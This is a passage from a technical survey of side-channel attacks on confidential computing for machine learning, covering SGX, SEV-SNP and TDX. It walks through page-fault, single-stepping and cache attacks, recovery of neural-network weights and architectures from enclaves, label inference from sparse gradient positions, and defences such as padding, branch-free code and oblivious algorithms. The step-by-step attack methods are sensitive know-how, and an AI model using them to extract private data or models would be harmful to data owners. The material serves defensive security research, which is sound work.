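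If the host repeats a step k times and sees each noisy sum, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of σC/√k. With C and σ both equal to 1, one person's example can move the sum by at most 1. An attacker who compares one run with that example and one without it faces noise of about 1.4 in the direction of the change. After 100 runs of each kind, the noise in the difference between the averages falls to about 0.14, so an example that moves the sum by 1 is easy to detect. The published ε would still describe a single run.

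Eichner and colleagues describe this averaging attack on repeated queries but do not carry it out. They also explain why saving the random seed, so that a repeated run adds identical noise, would not solve the problem. An attacker who controls the input could run the analysis with and without one person's data and subtract the results, which would cancel the noise and leave that person's exact contribution. Deriving the noise from the whole batch would stop this subtraction, but an attacker who can insert fake records could change one of them in each run to get fresh noise, then average the results as before.

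The host can do all of this only if it sees the noisy results. In federated learning it often can, since the server may receive a new model after every round. If the enclave releases only the final model, the host gets no noisy gradients to average by repeating one step. It would have to let each repeated run finish and compare the final models, which is harder because every later step depends on the earlier ones.

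*Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024) presents ElephantDP, an SGX system for differentially private queries that protects the privacy budget, the total ε that a dataset's owner allows. The host cannot roll the budget back, replay it or run two copies of the system that each use it, and keeping track of the budget added little overhead.

### Message lengths and memory use in Google's system

Eichner and colleagues did not address side channels in the first version of Google's system. Google has since used this kind of system to analyze transcripts from its Recorder app. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a language model in an SEV-SNP virtual machine sorts the transcripts into topics, and the system releases only totals with noise added.

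*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a Google insider might learn from such a system. It covers queries that add up numbers by group, such as the number of users of each app on each type of phone. Several virtual machines each process part of the data and send partial totals to another, which combines them and adds noise. The paper does not test neural network training.

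| Side channel | What the attacker needs | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages between machines | A view of the network traffic | Random padding, in use |
| Timing of messages | A view of the network traffic | Open problem |
| Amount of memory in use | Remote access to the host and ordinary monitoring tools | Random resizing, designed but not yet built |
| Data locations read or written | Root access to the host and a specialised attack | Open problem |
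| Code locations executed | Root access to the host and a specialised attack | Open problem |
| Changes in encrypted memory | Root access to the host and a specialised attack | Open problem |

In the message-length attack, an insider uses fake users to submit reports that all concern Android phones, so that the table of partial totals contains only Android entries. The message is 190 bytes long if the targeted person also reports Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if the person reports Reddit on an iPhone, because the program then adds a new entry to the table.

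To hide the difference, the program now adds a random number of bytes. Let Δ be the most one person can change the length. The padding is τ + η bytes, where η comes from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε and τ = Δ + (Δ/ε) ln(1/(2δ)). The offset τ makes a negative total very unlikely, and if one occurs the program adds nothing. With Δ = 27, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the padding averages about 257 bytes. It does not grow with the message, so the ratio of padding to message length halves when the number of groups doubles, as Bell-Clark and colleagues confirmed for 256 to 2,048 groups.

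The memory attack works in a similar way. A hash table, the usual structure for such totals, reserves more memory when its number of entries reaches fixed thresholds. The insider adds fake entries until the table is just below a threshold. If the target then adds a new entry, the table grows, and a standard Linux command shows a burst of page faults (the events that occur when a program touches memory not yet assigned to it). In the test, the table held 712,697 keys, and adding one more caused the burst.

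The proposed defence makes the table grow early, at a random point. It adds noise to both the threshold and the count of entries, and lowers the threshold so that the table never overflows. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the threshold drops by about 42 entries, which is negligible for a table of that size.

Random padding works better for a query that sends a few messages than for training, because each padded message still reveals a little, and these leaks add up over thousands of steps that use the same person's data. A training program can often send messages of constant length instead, because the size of a full gradient is known in advance. It can also reserve memory for the largest batch at the start. A program that trains on text of varying length would have to pad every batch to the same maximum length and spend time computing on the padding.

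### SNPeek

*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolkit used in the attacks in the last three rows of the table. The toolkit runs on AMD machines and helps developers measure how much their own programs leak from an SEV-SNP virtual machine. A modified hypervisor forces page faults to record which 4 KB pages the program uses. It can also record accesses to 64-byte cache lines, changes in 16-byte blocks of encrypted memory, and the processor's counts of events such as branches. The developer trains a classifier on traces from known inputs, then tests whether it can identify an unknown input from one trace.

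Recording is slow. A test program that normally took 0.46 milliseconds took 0.56 seconds with page tracing, about 1,200 times as long, and 8.67 seconds with single-stepping added. If page tracing alone slowed training by the same factor, one hour of work would take about seven weeks. An attacker would have to trace only a few training steps or risk the owner noticing.

The main test used a program that counts web addresses reported by users and adds noise to the totals. The attacker submitted 99 copies of one address, and the target then reported either the same address or a different one. After training on 1,500 traces of each case, a simple classifier told the two apart every time by counting page accesses. A different address added one more entry, so the program ran its noise-adding loop one more time. The length of the run therefore revealed which case had occurred, even though the published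 totals might satisfy differential privacy.

Zhang and colleagues then hid the number of loops by adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average for ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. The classifier could still succeed by using an earlier stage, in which the program fills the table, because the pages the program touched there depended on the address. They left a defence for that stage to future work.

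These attacks need only one trace of the target's data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the application already prevents rollback and that the attacker cannot submit an honest user's data twice. Without that protection, an attacker could collect many traces of the same input.

SNPeek also measured a covert channel, the kind of deliberate leak that Chiron's sandbox cannot block. A program inside the virtual machine wrote to one of 256 blocks of memory for each secret byte, and the hypervisor saw which block's ciphertext had changed. The channel carried at least 497 kilobits per second without errors. At that rate, hostile training code could send CIFAR's 50,000 training images to the host in about 41 minutes.

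## What do page and timing traces reveal about weights and architecture?

Even a program that isn't written to leak data can reveal information through the memory pages it touches and the time its instructions take. Researchers have used such traces to recover the first-layer weights of a small neural network in an SGX enclave, and the architecture of larger networks. In both cases, the enclave was using an already trained model to answer queries. How much of this a host could recover during training depends on what each kind of trace records.

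### From page faults to single instructions

*Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how an operating system can use its control of memory to record which pages a protected program accesses. The operating system withdraws access to a page. When the program next touches that page, the processor raises a page fault and passes control to the operating system, which notes the page number, restores access and lets the program continue. Repeating this produces an ordered list of pages. SGX hides the last 12 bits of each address, so the operating system sees only which 4 KB page was accessed, but the list contains no noise.

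Earlier side-channel attacks usually had to average many runs, which limited them mostly to cryptographic keys. Xu and colleagues needed only one run to extract text documents from a spell checker and a font library, and image outlines from a JPEG decoder. They had studied the public programs beforehand to learn which pages each input causes them to access. When two functions shared a page, the sequence of two or three pages leading up to the call was usually enough to tell them apart.

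Several defences then tried to hide page faults from the operating system. In *Telling Your Secrets Without Page Faults*, Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues (2017) showed that the host can track page use without them. The operating system keeps the page tables in ordinary memory, and each entry has an "accessed" bit, which the processor sets when the program uses the page, and a "dirty" bit, which it sets when the program writes to the page. The host can clear these bits and check them later. The resolution is still 4 KB, with little or no noise, and the host can also distinguish reads from writes. Van Bulck and colleagues used this method to recover signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library. A set bit does not show how often the program used the page, or in what order it used several pages, so the host has to interrupt the enclave frequently to get a detailed trace.

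Both methods miss repeated accesses to a page because the processor caches the page's address translation after the first access and stops reading the page table. A loop that fits in one code page and one data page therefore produces the same trace whether it runs ten times or a thousand.

Cache probing locates memory accesses more precisely than page traces do. The attacker fills part of a shared cache with its own data, lets the enclave run, and times how long it takes to read the data again. A slow read means that something displaced the data, probably the enclave. The method can resolve accesses to a single 64-byte cache line, but the measurements are noisy because other activity on the machine also displaces data. *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* (Hahnel, Cui and Peinado, 2017) describes two side channels beyond page faults. One of its attacks combined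 cache misses with timer interrupts to recover parts of images from an enclave. According to Kisand and Randmets, the attack lengthened a 62-millisecond task to 219 seconds.

Single-stepping gives the finest timing detail. *SGX-step* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2017) presented an open-source tool that uses the processor's timer to interrupt an enclave after every instruction. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the original tests, more than 97% of interrupts let exactly one instruction finish. The rest came too early and let none finish, and the host can discard those because the accessed bit of the enclave's code page stays clear.

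A host can use single-stepping to count exactly how many instructions a program executes on each page. With this count, it can distinguish two paths through a function even when both lie on the same page. The host can also time each instruction, because a processor finishes the current instruction before it responds to an interrupt. These times are noisy because they depend on the state of the caches and on neighbouring instructions.

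| Channel | What the host records | Resolution | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page faults | First access to each withdrawn page, in order | 4 KB | None |
| Accessed and dirty bits | Whether the program read or wrote a page since the last check | 4 KB | Little or none |
| Cache probing | Which parts of the cache the enclave used | 64 bytes | High |
| Single-stepping, counting | Number of instructions between page changes | One instruction | None if the timer is set cautiously |
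| Single-stepping, timing | Duration of each instruction | One instruction | Moderate, reduced by averaging |

*Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016) suggests that Intel considered page-level information too coarse to be a main concern. An attacker can recover much of the missing detail by counting instructions.

### How a branch in the exponential function reveals a weight

A neuron applies an activation function σ to the sum of its weighted inputs and bias. Several common activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, use the exponential function. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) found that the exponential function in SGX's standard library takes different execution paths for different inputs. For inputs above 88.72, the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and the function returns after 17 instructions.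 For inputs below about −103.97, the result rounds to zero, and the function returns after 18. Inputs in between follow longer paths. The function has 11 cases in all, so a host that counts instructions learns which range the neuron's sum fell into.

One range says little about a weight. An attacker who can choose the inputs, however, can look for the exact input at which the neuron passes from one range to the next. Take a neuron with one input x, an unknown weight w and an unknown bias b, and let t₁ and t₂ be two known boundaries. If the neuron crosses them at inputs x₁ and x₂, then

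wx₁ + b = t₁ and wx₂ + b = t₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

w = (t₁ − t₂)/(x₁ − x₂) and b = t₁ − wx₁.

Suppose the crossings are at x₁ = 44.111 and x₂ = −52.236. The boundaries, 88.722 and −103.972, are 192.694 apart, and the inputs are 96.347 apart, so w = 2 and b = 0.5.

The attacker finds each crossing by binary search, starting with one input on each side of the boundary, querying the midpoint, and keeping the half that contains the crossing. Twenty queries narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original width.

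A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns (11 weights and a bias), so the attacker needs 12 equations. To get each equation, it holds all but one of the inputs at small random values and searches over values of the remaining input. The equations must use at least two different boundaries, because if they all used the same boundary t, weights of zero and a bias of t would satisfy every one. Before searching, the attacker tries large inputs to learn each weight's sign and a good starting point.

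Spielman and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. It ran in a real SGX enclave, using a microcontroller version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The first layer had 100 neurons and 1,200 parameters. Its activation function was the exponential function, which is unusual but made the leak easy to demonstrate. The trace showed the layer's code calling this function once per neuron, always in the same order, so the researchers could match each count to its neuron.

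The attack recovered every parameter in that layer, with an average error of 0.8% after 20 search steps per equation and about 0.05% after 25. The worst parameter was off by 450% after 20 steps and still by 15% after 55, if the paper reports average and maximum errors on the same scale. Spielman and colleagues suspect that these large errors come from numerical problems with neurons that have very small weights. Adding three equations per neuron reduced the maximum error by 28% in a test with 25 steps.

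Attacking the whole layer would take 24,000 queries (20 steps for each of 12 equations for each of 100 neurons), plus the initial trials. An example log in the paper records 1,439 runs of the enclave in 953 seconds, and at that speed the attack would take about four and a half hours. Earlier attacks that copy a model from its outputs need around 100 queries per parameter. This attack doesn't use the outputs, but the attacker must control the machine, know the architecture and the program, and be allowed to submit extreme inputs. An enclave that rescaled its inputs to a fixed range would block the fast search.

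### Deeper layers and other libraries

The attacker can't feed numbers directly into the second layer, because its inputs are the first layer's outputs. Once the attacker knows the first layer's parameters, they can calculate which inputs would produce a desired output, but some outputs are impossible. A sigmoid only produces values between 0 and 1, so with ordinary weights the next neuron's sum will never come near 88.

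The exponential function also has six boundaries close to zero, between about −1.04 and 1.04. Spielman and colleagues looked for these in a small network trained to multiply two numbers, with a layer of four sigmoid neurons followed by a layer of eight. They recovered the first layer as before, this time through a branch in TensorFlow's sigmoid code. For the first neuron of the second layer, they found 35 sets of inputs at which it crossed a boundary, seven times as many as its five unknowns required. But the paths on either side of zero look alike, so they could not tell whether a crossing was positive or negative, and could not solve for the parameters. The paper's abstract reports partial recovery from deeper layers, but in this experiment they recovered only the crossings and no weights.

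Spielman and colleagues also checked other machine learning libraries for memory accesses that depend on the input. "Leaks" in the table means they found such accesses.

| Library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow for microcontrollers in SGX, compiled without optimisation | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| The same, compiled for small size | Safe | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
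| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Leaks | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow on an ordinary processor | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Not applicable | Leaks | Safe with certain processor instructions |

ReLU, the most common activation function in image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. When compiled without optimisation, its code contained a jump that the program took or skipped depending on the number's sign. Compiling the same source code for small size removed the jump.

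The larger libraries did better because they use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and work best without branches. This protection is a side effect of optimizing for speed, and it can fail in an enclave. PyTorch's softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, uses branch-free code only if the processor is reported to support certain vector instructions. An SGX enclave usually has to get that information from the host, so a hostile host can claim the instructions are unsupported and force PyTorch to use the version that leaks. The entry for TensorFlow's exponential is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, that function calls a standard library version that depends heavily on the input.

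### Reading the architecture from instruction times

The attack on weights starts from a known architecture. Park, Kong and colleagues, in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, presented in February 2026, recover an unknown one. Their method relies on the fact that a convolutional layer calls different functions from a pooling layer, and that a layer with more filters repeats its loops more often. It has four stages:

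1. The host single-steps the enclave while it answers a query, and records how long each instruction took and which page it used. It averages several such traces to reduce the noise.
2. A neural network trained on traces from known models assigns each instruction to a function. A single duration is almost useless for this, since most instructions take a few cycles, but a run of them forms a recognisable pattern.
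3. A statistical model divides each function into short stretches of code without branches and counts how often each one ran.
4. The attacker matches the sequence of functions to layer types and the counts to settings such as the number of filters. If the sequence contains errors, the attacker takes the closest known one.

Park and colleagues trained the method on 300 randomly generated models and tested it on 100 others, using three libraries in SGX enclaves. On average, it correctly recovered 97.3% of a model's layers and settings with Darknet, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime. The lowest results for a single model were 75.0%, 68.2% and 65.5%, respectively.

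The method found the correct number of layers every time. It was least accurate on the size and stride of pooling windows, which it got right 71% of the time in Darknet and 58% in TensorFlow Lite. In Darknet, only one function reveals those settings, whereas several reveal the output size of a fully connected layer, so an error in one of those functions matters less.

Even an imperfect copy of the architecture was useful. Park and colleagues trained a model with the architecture they had recovered from LeNet, a small image network, and used it to make slightly altered pictures intended to fool the original. The original misclassified 57.8% of them, compared with at most 34% of the pictures made with each of four well-known architectures. The recovered architecture could also help an attacker target the weights. HyperTheft, which copies models by watching encrypted memory on AMD machines,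 works better when the architecture is known.

The attacker must know which library and version the enclave uses and have a copy of the program to study. The attacker must also be able to run the model repeatedly, since Park and colleagues averaged fifty traces for each model under attack. They used a desktop computer set up to keep noise low and assumed square input images of known size. A busy cloud server would probably produce noisier traces, although a hostile host can decide what else runs on it.

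### What carries over to training

Neither attack has been tested on training, which Spielman and colleagues leave for future research. The rest of this comparison is inferred from how the two attacks and training work.

The attack on the architecture should carry over well to training, because the layers and their settings normally stay the same throughout while the weights change. A training run repeats the same code thousands of times, so the host can collect fifty traces without sending any queries. Ordinary matrix arithmetic follows the same execution path whatever the numbers are, so the host can still average traces from different batches.

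The host can also measure more during training, because each layer runs in both the forward and backward passes. An attacker could use the trace from one pass to correct errors in the other. In Darknet, Park and colleagues had to tell dropout layers from cost layers by their neighbours, because neither does any work during inference. During training, a dropout layer switches off random neurons and a cost layer computes the loss, so their traces should differ. The attacker would need a new classifier that covers the backward functions. The attack would also require a library that supports training, which TensorFlow Lite does not.

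Leaking the architecture does not affect Plinius, which treats it as public. Citadel is designed to hide the model's architecture, so the leak would defeat that protection, although Citadel's threat model excludes side channels. The leak also matters in Chiron, where the choice of architecture can reveal information about the customer's records.

The attack on the weights carries over to training much less well, because it requires the weights to stay fixed. Solving for one neuron in the insurance network took 12 searches of 20 steps, or 240 queries. In the paper's example log, one neuron's weights had magnitudes between 0.08 and 0.29. If each query were a training step that moved a weight by 0.001 in the same direction, the weight would have shifted by 0.24 by the time the attacker finished. The problem is smaller late in training, when the weights have almost stopped changing.

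The host usually can't choose the inputs and doesn't know them. At step k the neuron computes wₖxₖ + bₖ, and the trace reveals only the range that contains the sum. Because the record xₖ is encrypted, the host gets one rough inequality in which wₖ, xₖ and bₖ are all unknown. Even thousands of these inequalities don't let the host solve for any particular weight, because each involves a new record and slightly different weights. But they may reveal something about the records, especially if the model is public.

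An attacker who contributes to a pooled dataset knows some of the inputs. All the records in a batch pass through the same weights, so 128 planted records would give 128 readings of one fixed neuron. But the attacker has to choose them all in advance, whereas a binary search picks each input after seeing the last result. 128 fixed test points divide a line into at most 129 intervals, while a 20-step binary search can distinguish about a million. The planted records would also need extreme values, which many training programs remove by rescaling. If the activation function is a plain exponential, a single overflow could ruin the run and alert the owner.

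In some situations the weights do stand still:

- Many programs pause regularly to test the model on held-out data. This is ordinary inference, and an attacker who supplied some of that data would know the inputs.
- A host that can restart the program from the same checkpoint gets the same weights every time. If it can also change the planted records between restarts, it can carry out a proper binary search. Limits on restarts therefore help to protect the weights as well as the records.
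- After training, an enclave may answer queries with the finished model. Spielman and colleagues attacked exactly this situation.

Recovering gradients by subtracting successive values of a weight would be harder still, because the error in each recovered value would have to be smaller than the change between them. A 1% error on a weight of 0.2 is 0.002, twice the change of 0.001 assumed above.

Single-stepping is also slow. Chiron assumes that each enclave exit takes 3 to 4 microseconds, and at that rate, single-stepping through one training step of a billion instructions would take about an hour. But the host can let the matrix arithmetic run at normal speed and count instructions only on the page that contains the activation function. Tracing the architecture takes longer, but the host needs to trace only a few dozen of the thousands of training steps and can spread them over the run.

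What leaks also depends on the library. Spielman and colleagues found their clearest leaks in software for microcontrollers, which is easy to fit into an enclave but isn't used for large training jobs. PyTorch is used for those jobs, and its sigmoid function also leaks. They did not examine Darknet, on which Plinius is built. However, Darknet code that Park and colleagues quote computes the sigmoid by calling the standard exponential function, so a Darknet enclave that uses this activation may have the same weakness.

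### Branch-free arithmetic and compiled code

The direct remedy for the leak in the exponential function is to write the function without branches. The program computes the result for every case and then selects the right one with arithmetic or a special processor instruction, so it executes the same instructions for every input. Cryptographers have long written code this way. It requires some extra computation, but activation functions usually take up a small part of a training step, and vector instructions offset some of the added time.

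A compiler may put branches back into code written without them. Kisand and Randmets describe a short function that chooses between two numbers without a branch. Some versions of the Clang compiler added one when compiling it for older 32-bit processors. On a current 64-bit processor the function was safe by itself, but when another function used it to choose between two floating-point numbers, the compiler merged the two functions and produced a branch. Developers therefore have to check the machine code, and recheck it after every change of compiler, settings or source code. If a library chooses between several versions of a function when it starts, as PyTorch does for softmax, they have to check each version or build the enclave with only one.

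Code without branches can still take a variable amount of time. Division and square roots are slower for some numbers than for others, and multiplication is slower with denormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the processor stores them in a special format. Kisand and Randmets advise developers to assume that no floating-point operation takes constant time, and to switch the processor to a mode that treats denormal numbers as zero. That mode may be especially useful in training, since gradients are often very small.

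Branch-free arithmetic does little to stop the attack on the architecture. Park and colleagues identify functions from the pattern of many instruction times, and a convolution has a recognizable pattern even without secret-dependent branches. To hide the architecture, every layer would have to run the same code for the same length of time, or the program would have to add dummy layers. Either would waste a large part of the computation. Publishing the architecture avoids that waste, if the owner can accept it.

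### Protections against single-stepping

Intel and academic researchers developed AEX-Notify to stop precise single-stepping in SGX. It lets an enclave run a small trusted routine after every interruption. Constable and colleagues use this routine to load the code and data that the next instruction needs, so the instruction finishes quickly. The host's timer is then unlikely to interrupt the enclave after exactly one instruction, and the host loses its exact count of instructions. They found that the routine can prepare 98.0% of the instructions in the 106 SGX programs they examined.

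AEX-Notify does not address page faults, which Constable and colleagues place outside their scope. The host can still see which pages the enclave uses, but not how many instructions it executes on each. Spielman and colleagues therefore expect AEX-Notify to hinder their attack without fully preventing leaks. The original method distinguishes the exponential function's paths by counting instructions. A host that sees only page accesses could distinguish them only if they lay on different pages.

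AEX-Notify also has to be enabled, which requires a recent processor and a suitable routine in the enclave's software. Intel's development kit has included such a routine since version 2.22, but Park and colleagues list seven other frameworks, including Gramine, that do not yet support the feature. A data owner who relies on AEX-Notify should check that the attested program uses it.

Confidential virtual machines also need protection from single-stepping. *SEV-Step: A Single-Stepping Framework for AMD-SEV* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) brought the technique to AMD's SEV. Intel's TDX has a built-in countermeasure that, according to Wilke's doctoral dissertation, detects signs of single-stepping and then switches to a preventive mode.

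In 2024, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth found a flaw in the detector that let them get past it, which they describe in *TDXdown*. An attacker could do this by manipulating the processor's frequency, according to heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions*. *TDXdown* also describes a second technique, StumbleStepping. The host cannot choose when the virtual machine stops but still learns how many instructions the machine executed, according to a talk abstract, *Examining Control Flow Leakage Attacks on TEEs*. The attack on weights mainly needs that count. The researchers demonstrated both techniques on cryptographic signatures, not on neural networks.

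Intel fixed the first flaw in version 1.5.06 of its TDX module and left the second to application developers. Intel's 2024 security announcement, *TDXDown*, describes the affected protections as "defense-in-depth features", meaning extra layers of protection. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues defeated the fix in 2025 with another way to single-step TDX, described in *TDXploit*. The new attack exploits a basic flaw in the countermeasure itself, and *TDXploit* reports its accuracy as over 99.99%, higher than that of earlier attacks. A training program in TDX therefore needs branch-free activation functions as much as one in SGX does.

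## When do memory accesses expose the training data, and what does hiding them cost?

Branch-free code hides which path a program takes, but not which addresses it reads. When the program looks up a secret word in a table, the address depends on the word, so a host that sees the address learns something about the record without first recovering the model.

### What "oblivious" means

Kato and colleagues give a formal definition of an oblivious program, one whose memory accesses do not depend on secret data. Let Accesses(λ, I) be the ordered list of memory accesses that a program makes on input I, where λ is a security parameter such as the length of a key. The program is δ-statistically oblivious if, for any two inputs I and I′ of equal length,

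distance(Accesses(λ, I), Accesses(λ, I′)) ≤ δ(λ).

A program may make random choices, so the distance is the statistical distance between two probability distributions of access lists. It is 0 if the two inputs produce identical distributions and 1 if no list could come from both. An attacker who sees one list and guesses which of two equally likely inputs produced it is right with probability at most (1 + δ)/2, which is no better than chance when δ = 0. A program is fully oblivious if δ is negligibly small.

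The words "of equal length" allow an oblivious program to reveal the size of its input, such as the length of a clinical note.

Whether a program counts as oblivious also depends on how finely the host can observe addresses. A program may always access the same 64-byte cache lines but different numbers within each line. It is then oblivious against a host that can distinguish only cache lines, but not against one that sees exact addresses.

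### Are standard layers oblivious already?

In *PRIVADO*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) found a branch that depends on the input in the machine learning library Torch. Torch's code for ReLU goes through a layer's outputs one by one, overwriting an output with zero if it is at or below zero and writing nothing otherwise. The pattern of writes therefore shows which neurons are active. By contrast, *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which describes a way to divide inference between an enclave and a GPU, treats the standard layers of a neural network as already oblivious, meaning that their memory accesses don't depend on the data.

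Grover and colleagues used this pattern to guess what an encrypted picture showed. The attacker runs its own pictures through the target model and records the accesses at the ReLU layers and the class the model predicts. It then trains a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict the class from the accesses, and applies it to the accesses recorded for a victim's picture. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack identified the class 97% of the time, and the target network was 99% accurate. On the ten-class CIFAR images, the attack reached 71%, and the network was 79% accurate.

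These figures assume a trace detailed enough to show which outputs the program overwrote. A list of pages would not show this, because a 4 KB page holds 1,024 outputs. A host could get that detail by single-stepping the enclave and checking after each instruction whether the program had written to the page.

The two views are compatible because one is about the arithmetic and the other is about a library's code. ReLU does not need a branch, but Grover and colleagues list PyTorch, Caffe and TensorFlow among the libraries that commonly implement it with one. Spielman and colleagues nevertheless found no leak in the ReLU of PyTorch or ordinary TensorFlow, so a layer's name is not enough to tell whether it leaks.

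Fixing this kind of leak adds fairly little running time. Grover and colleagues observed that in nearly all the data-dependent branches in such libraries, the program either assigns a value to a variable or does nothing. Their tool automatically finds these branches and replaces them with code that always assigns a value, either the new one or the old one. Across 11 networks, the whole system added 17.18% to the running time on average. All of this work was on inference, and nobody seems to have tried the attack on training. During training, the attacker would have to keep retraining the classifier as the weights changed, perhaps using records it had planted in the same batches.

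Training also has a leak that inference does not. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, often two by two, and its code can contain the same kind of branch as ReLU. In the backward pass, the error signal goes only to the value that was largest, so a typical program stores that value's position and later writes to its address. In a layer 32 values wide, each row is 128 bytes, so a host that can distinguish cache lines learns which of the window's two rows held the largest value. An oblivious version would write to all four positions, multiplying the error by one for the largest value and by zero for the others.

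### Where the address is the secret

ReLU and max-pooling visit every value in a layer, so hiding what they do requires little extra work. Hiding memory accesses is harder when a program saves time by visiting only part of a large table.

| Step in training | Does the address depend on the data? | What the host could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication and convolution | No | Dimensions |
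| ReLU | Not if the compiled code has no branch | Which neurons are active |
| Max-pooling, backward pass | Yes, in typical code | Roughly where the largest values were |
| Embedding lookup | Yes | Words in a text, or products a customer bought |
| Adding sparse gradients | Yes | Which parameters a participant's data changed most |
| Selecting neurons for each input | Yes | Which inputs resemble one another, and perhaps their subject |

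An embedding table holds a row of numbers for each word. If each row has 256 four-byte numbers, it fills 16 cache lines, and four rows share a page. A host that can observe only which pages are accessed can narrow a word down to four candidates, and one that can observe cache lines can identify it. The backward pass updates the same rows, so the host can observe them being accessed again.

The simplest protection is for the program to read the whole table for every word and keep only the row it needs. A table of 50,000 such rows is about 51 MB. A batch of 32 texts with 128 words each needs 4,096 lookups, so the program would read about 210 GB per batch, which takes around ten seconds at 20 GB a second. Qu and colleagues mention LAORAM (2023), which reduces the overhead of protected lookups by grouping accesses together, since a training program can know in advance which rows it will need.

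### How the positions of gradients reveal labels

The best-documented leak of this kind during training occurs in federated learning. In OLIVE, a system designed by Kato and colleagues, an enclave on the server adds up updates from many participants. To save network traffic, each participant sends only the k entries of its update with the largest absolute values (top-k sparsification). It lists each entry's position in the model and its value, and encrypts the whole list.

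Adding up full updates is oblivious because the enclave adds entry 1 to total 1, entry 2 to total 2, and so on, whatever the values are. With sparse updates, the enclave reads each pair of position and value and adds the value to the total at that position, so the sequence of accesses matches the sequence of positions exactly. Two updates with different positions can never produce the same trace, so δ is 1, the worst possible value.

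An example that Kato and colleagues give to illustrate their defence also shows the leak. The model has four parameters, and each of three participants sends two entries:

- Participant A sends (1, 0.2) and (4, 0.5).
- Participant B sends (2, 0.6) and (4, 0.2).
- Participant C sends (1, 0.1) and (4, 0.2).

The host cannot see the values, but it sees the enclave write to totals 1 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 4. Suppose the host also has labelled scans and finds that benign ones mostly change parameters 1 and 4, while malignant ones mostly change 2 and 4. It can compare B's positions with each set using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions two sets share divided by the number in either set. The similarity is 1 for the malignant set and 1/3 for the benign set, so B probably holds malignant scans.

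The full attack works in the same way:

1. In each round, the host records the positions at which the enclave adds each participant's entries.
2. The host takes the current model and its own test data for one label at a time, computes the gradient, and notes the k largest entries. This gives a typical set of positions for each label.
3. After the last round, it scores every label for each participant, either by Jaccard similarity or with a neural network trained on the typical sets.
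4. If it knows how many labels a participant has, it picks that many with the highest scores. Otherwise it divides the scores into a high and a low group and picks the high one.

Besides the memory trace, the attacker needs only the model after every round and some representative labelled data, both of which OLIVE's threat model already assumes are available. The attacker needs little of this data; on MNIST, the attack worked almost as well with ten examples per digit as with the full test set of 10,000 pictures.

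Kato and colleagues tested the attack with 1,000 simulated participants, a tenth of whom took part in each round. In one test, each participant had pictures from two of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small images. When participants sent the largest 1.25% of their entries, the attack identified the classes with about 90% accuracy or better. Guessing would almost never succeed, since there are 4,950 possible pairs. The success rate was close to 100% when participants sent only 0.3% of entries, but low when they sent 10%, because a longer list contains more positions that have little to do with the labels. Stronger compression therefore reduces traffic but leaks more. The attack also recovered a participant's full set of labels less reliably as the number of labels grew.

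The simple Jaccard method did about as well as the neural networks on every dataset except MNIST. Because it compares sets, participants cannot defeat it by shuffling their lists before sending them.

These experiments assume that the host already has the memory trace. Kato and colleagues assume it can observe cache lines and cite the page-fault attack of Xu and colleagues, but that attack reveals only which 4 KB pages are accessed. On a small network for the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, Kato and colleagues found that grouping positions by cache line, 16 parameters at a time, barely changed the results. A host that saw only pages would learn much less, because the network's 62,006 parameters fill 61 pages and a participant who sends a tenth of them touches practically every page. To learn more, the host would have to count the accesses to each page or probe the cache, and cache measurements are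 noisy. The reported accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of what a host could achieve on a real machine.

Differential privacy does not stop the attack if the enclave adds the noise to the totals, because the host has already seen the positions by then. With a noise multiplier of 1.12, the success rates hardly changed. On MNIST, the attack began to weaken only when the multiplier exceeded about 4, and models trained with that much noise were no longer useful.

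Sending random entries instead of the largest ones would remove the leak, because random positions don't depend on the data. But sending the largest entries (top-k sparsification) gives better models, especially when participants send less than 1% of their entries. The same leak could arise outside federated learning if several enclaves trained a network together and exchanged only their largest gradient entries.

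### Tools for hiding accesses

*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) brought oblivious machine learning to SGX. Several parties pool their data in an enclave, which runs oblivious versions of neural networks, support vector machines, matrix factorisation, decision trees and k-means clustering. These versions rely on a few basic operations that later systems, including OLIVE and TENNOR, also use.

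**Conditional moves.** On Intel's processors, branch-free code can select a result with the CMOV instruction, which copies a value from one register to another only if a condition holds. An oblivious program then writes to memory whether or not the condition holds. The host cannot see the registers, so it cannot tell from the write which value the program kept. It may still be able to tell if it can see whether the encrypted contents changed.

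A linear scan hides which array element a program uses by reading every element and keeping the right one with conditional moves. This is fast for short arrays because processors read consecutive addresses quickly, but the time for each access grows in proportion to the array's length.

**Oblivious sorting.** In ordinary sorting methods, the next comparison depends on the results so far. In 1968 Kenneth Batcher published sorting networks, which fix the list of comparisons in advance. The bitonic version always makes the same six comparisons to sort four numbers, and conditional moves hide whether the program swapped each pair. Sorting n items this way takes on the order of n(log n)² steps, compared with n log n for the best ordinary methods.

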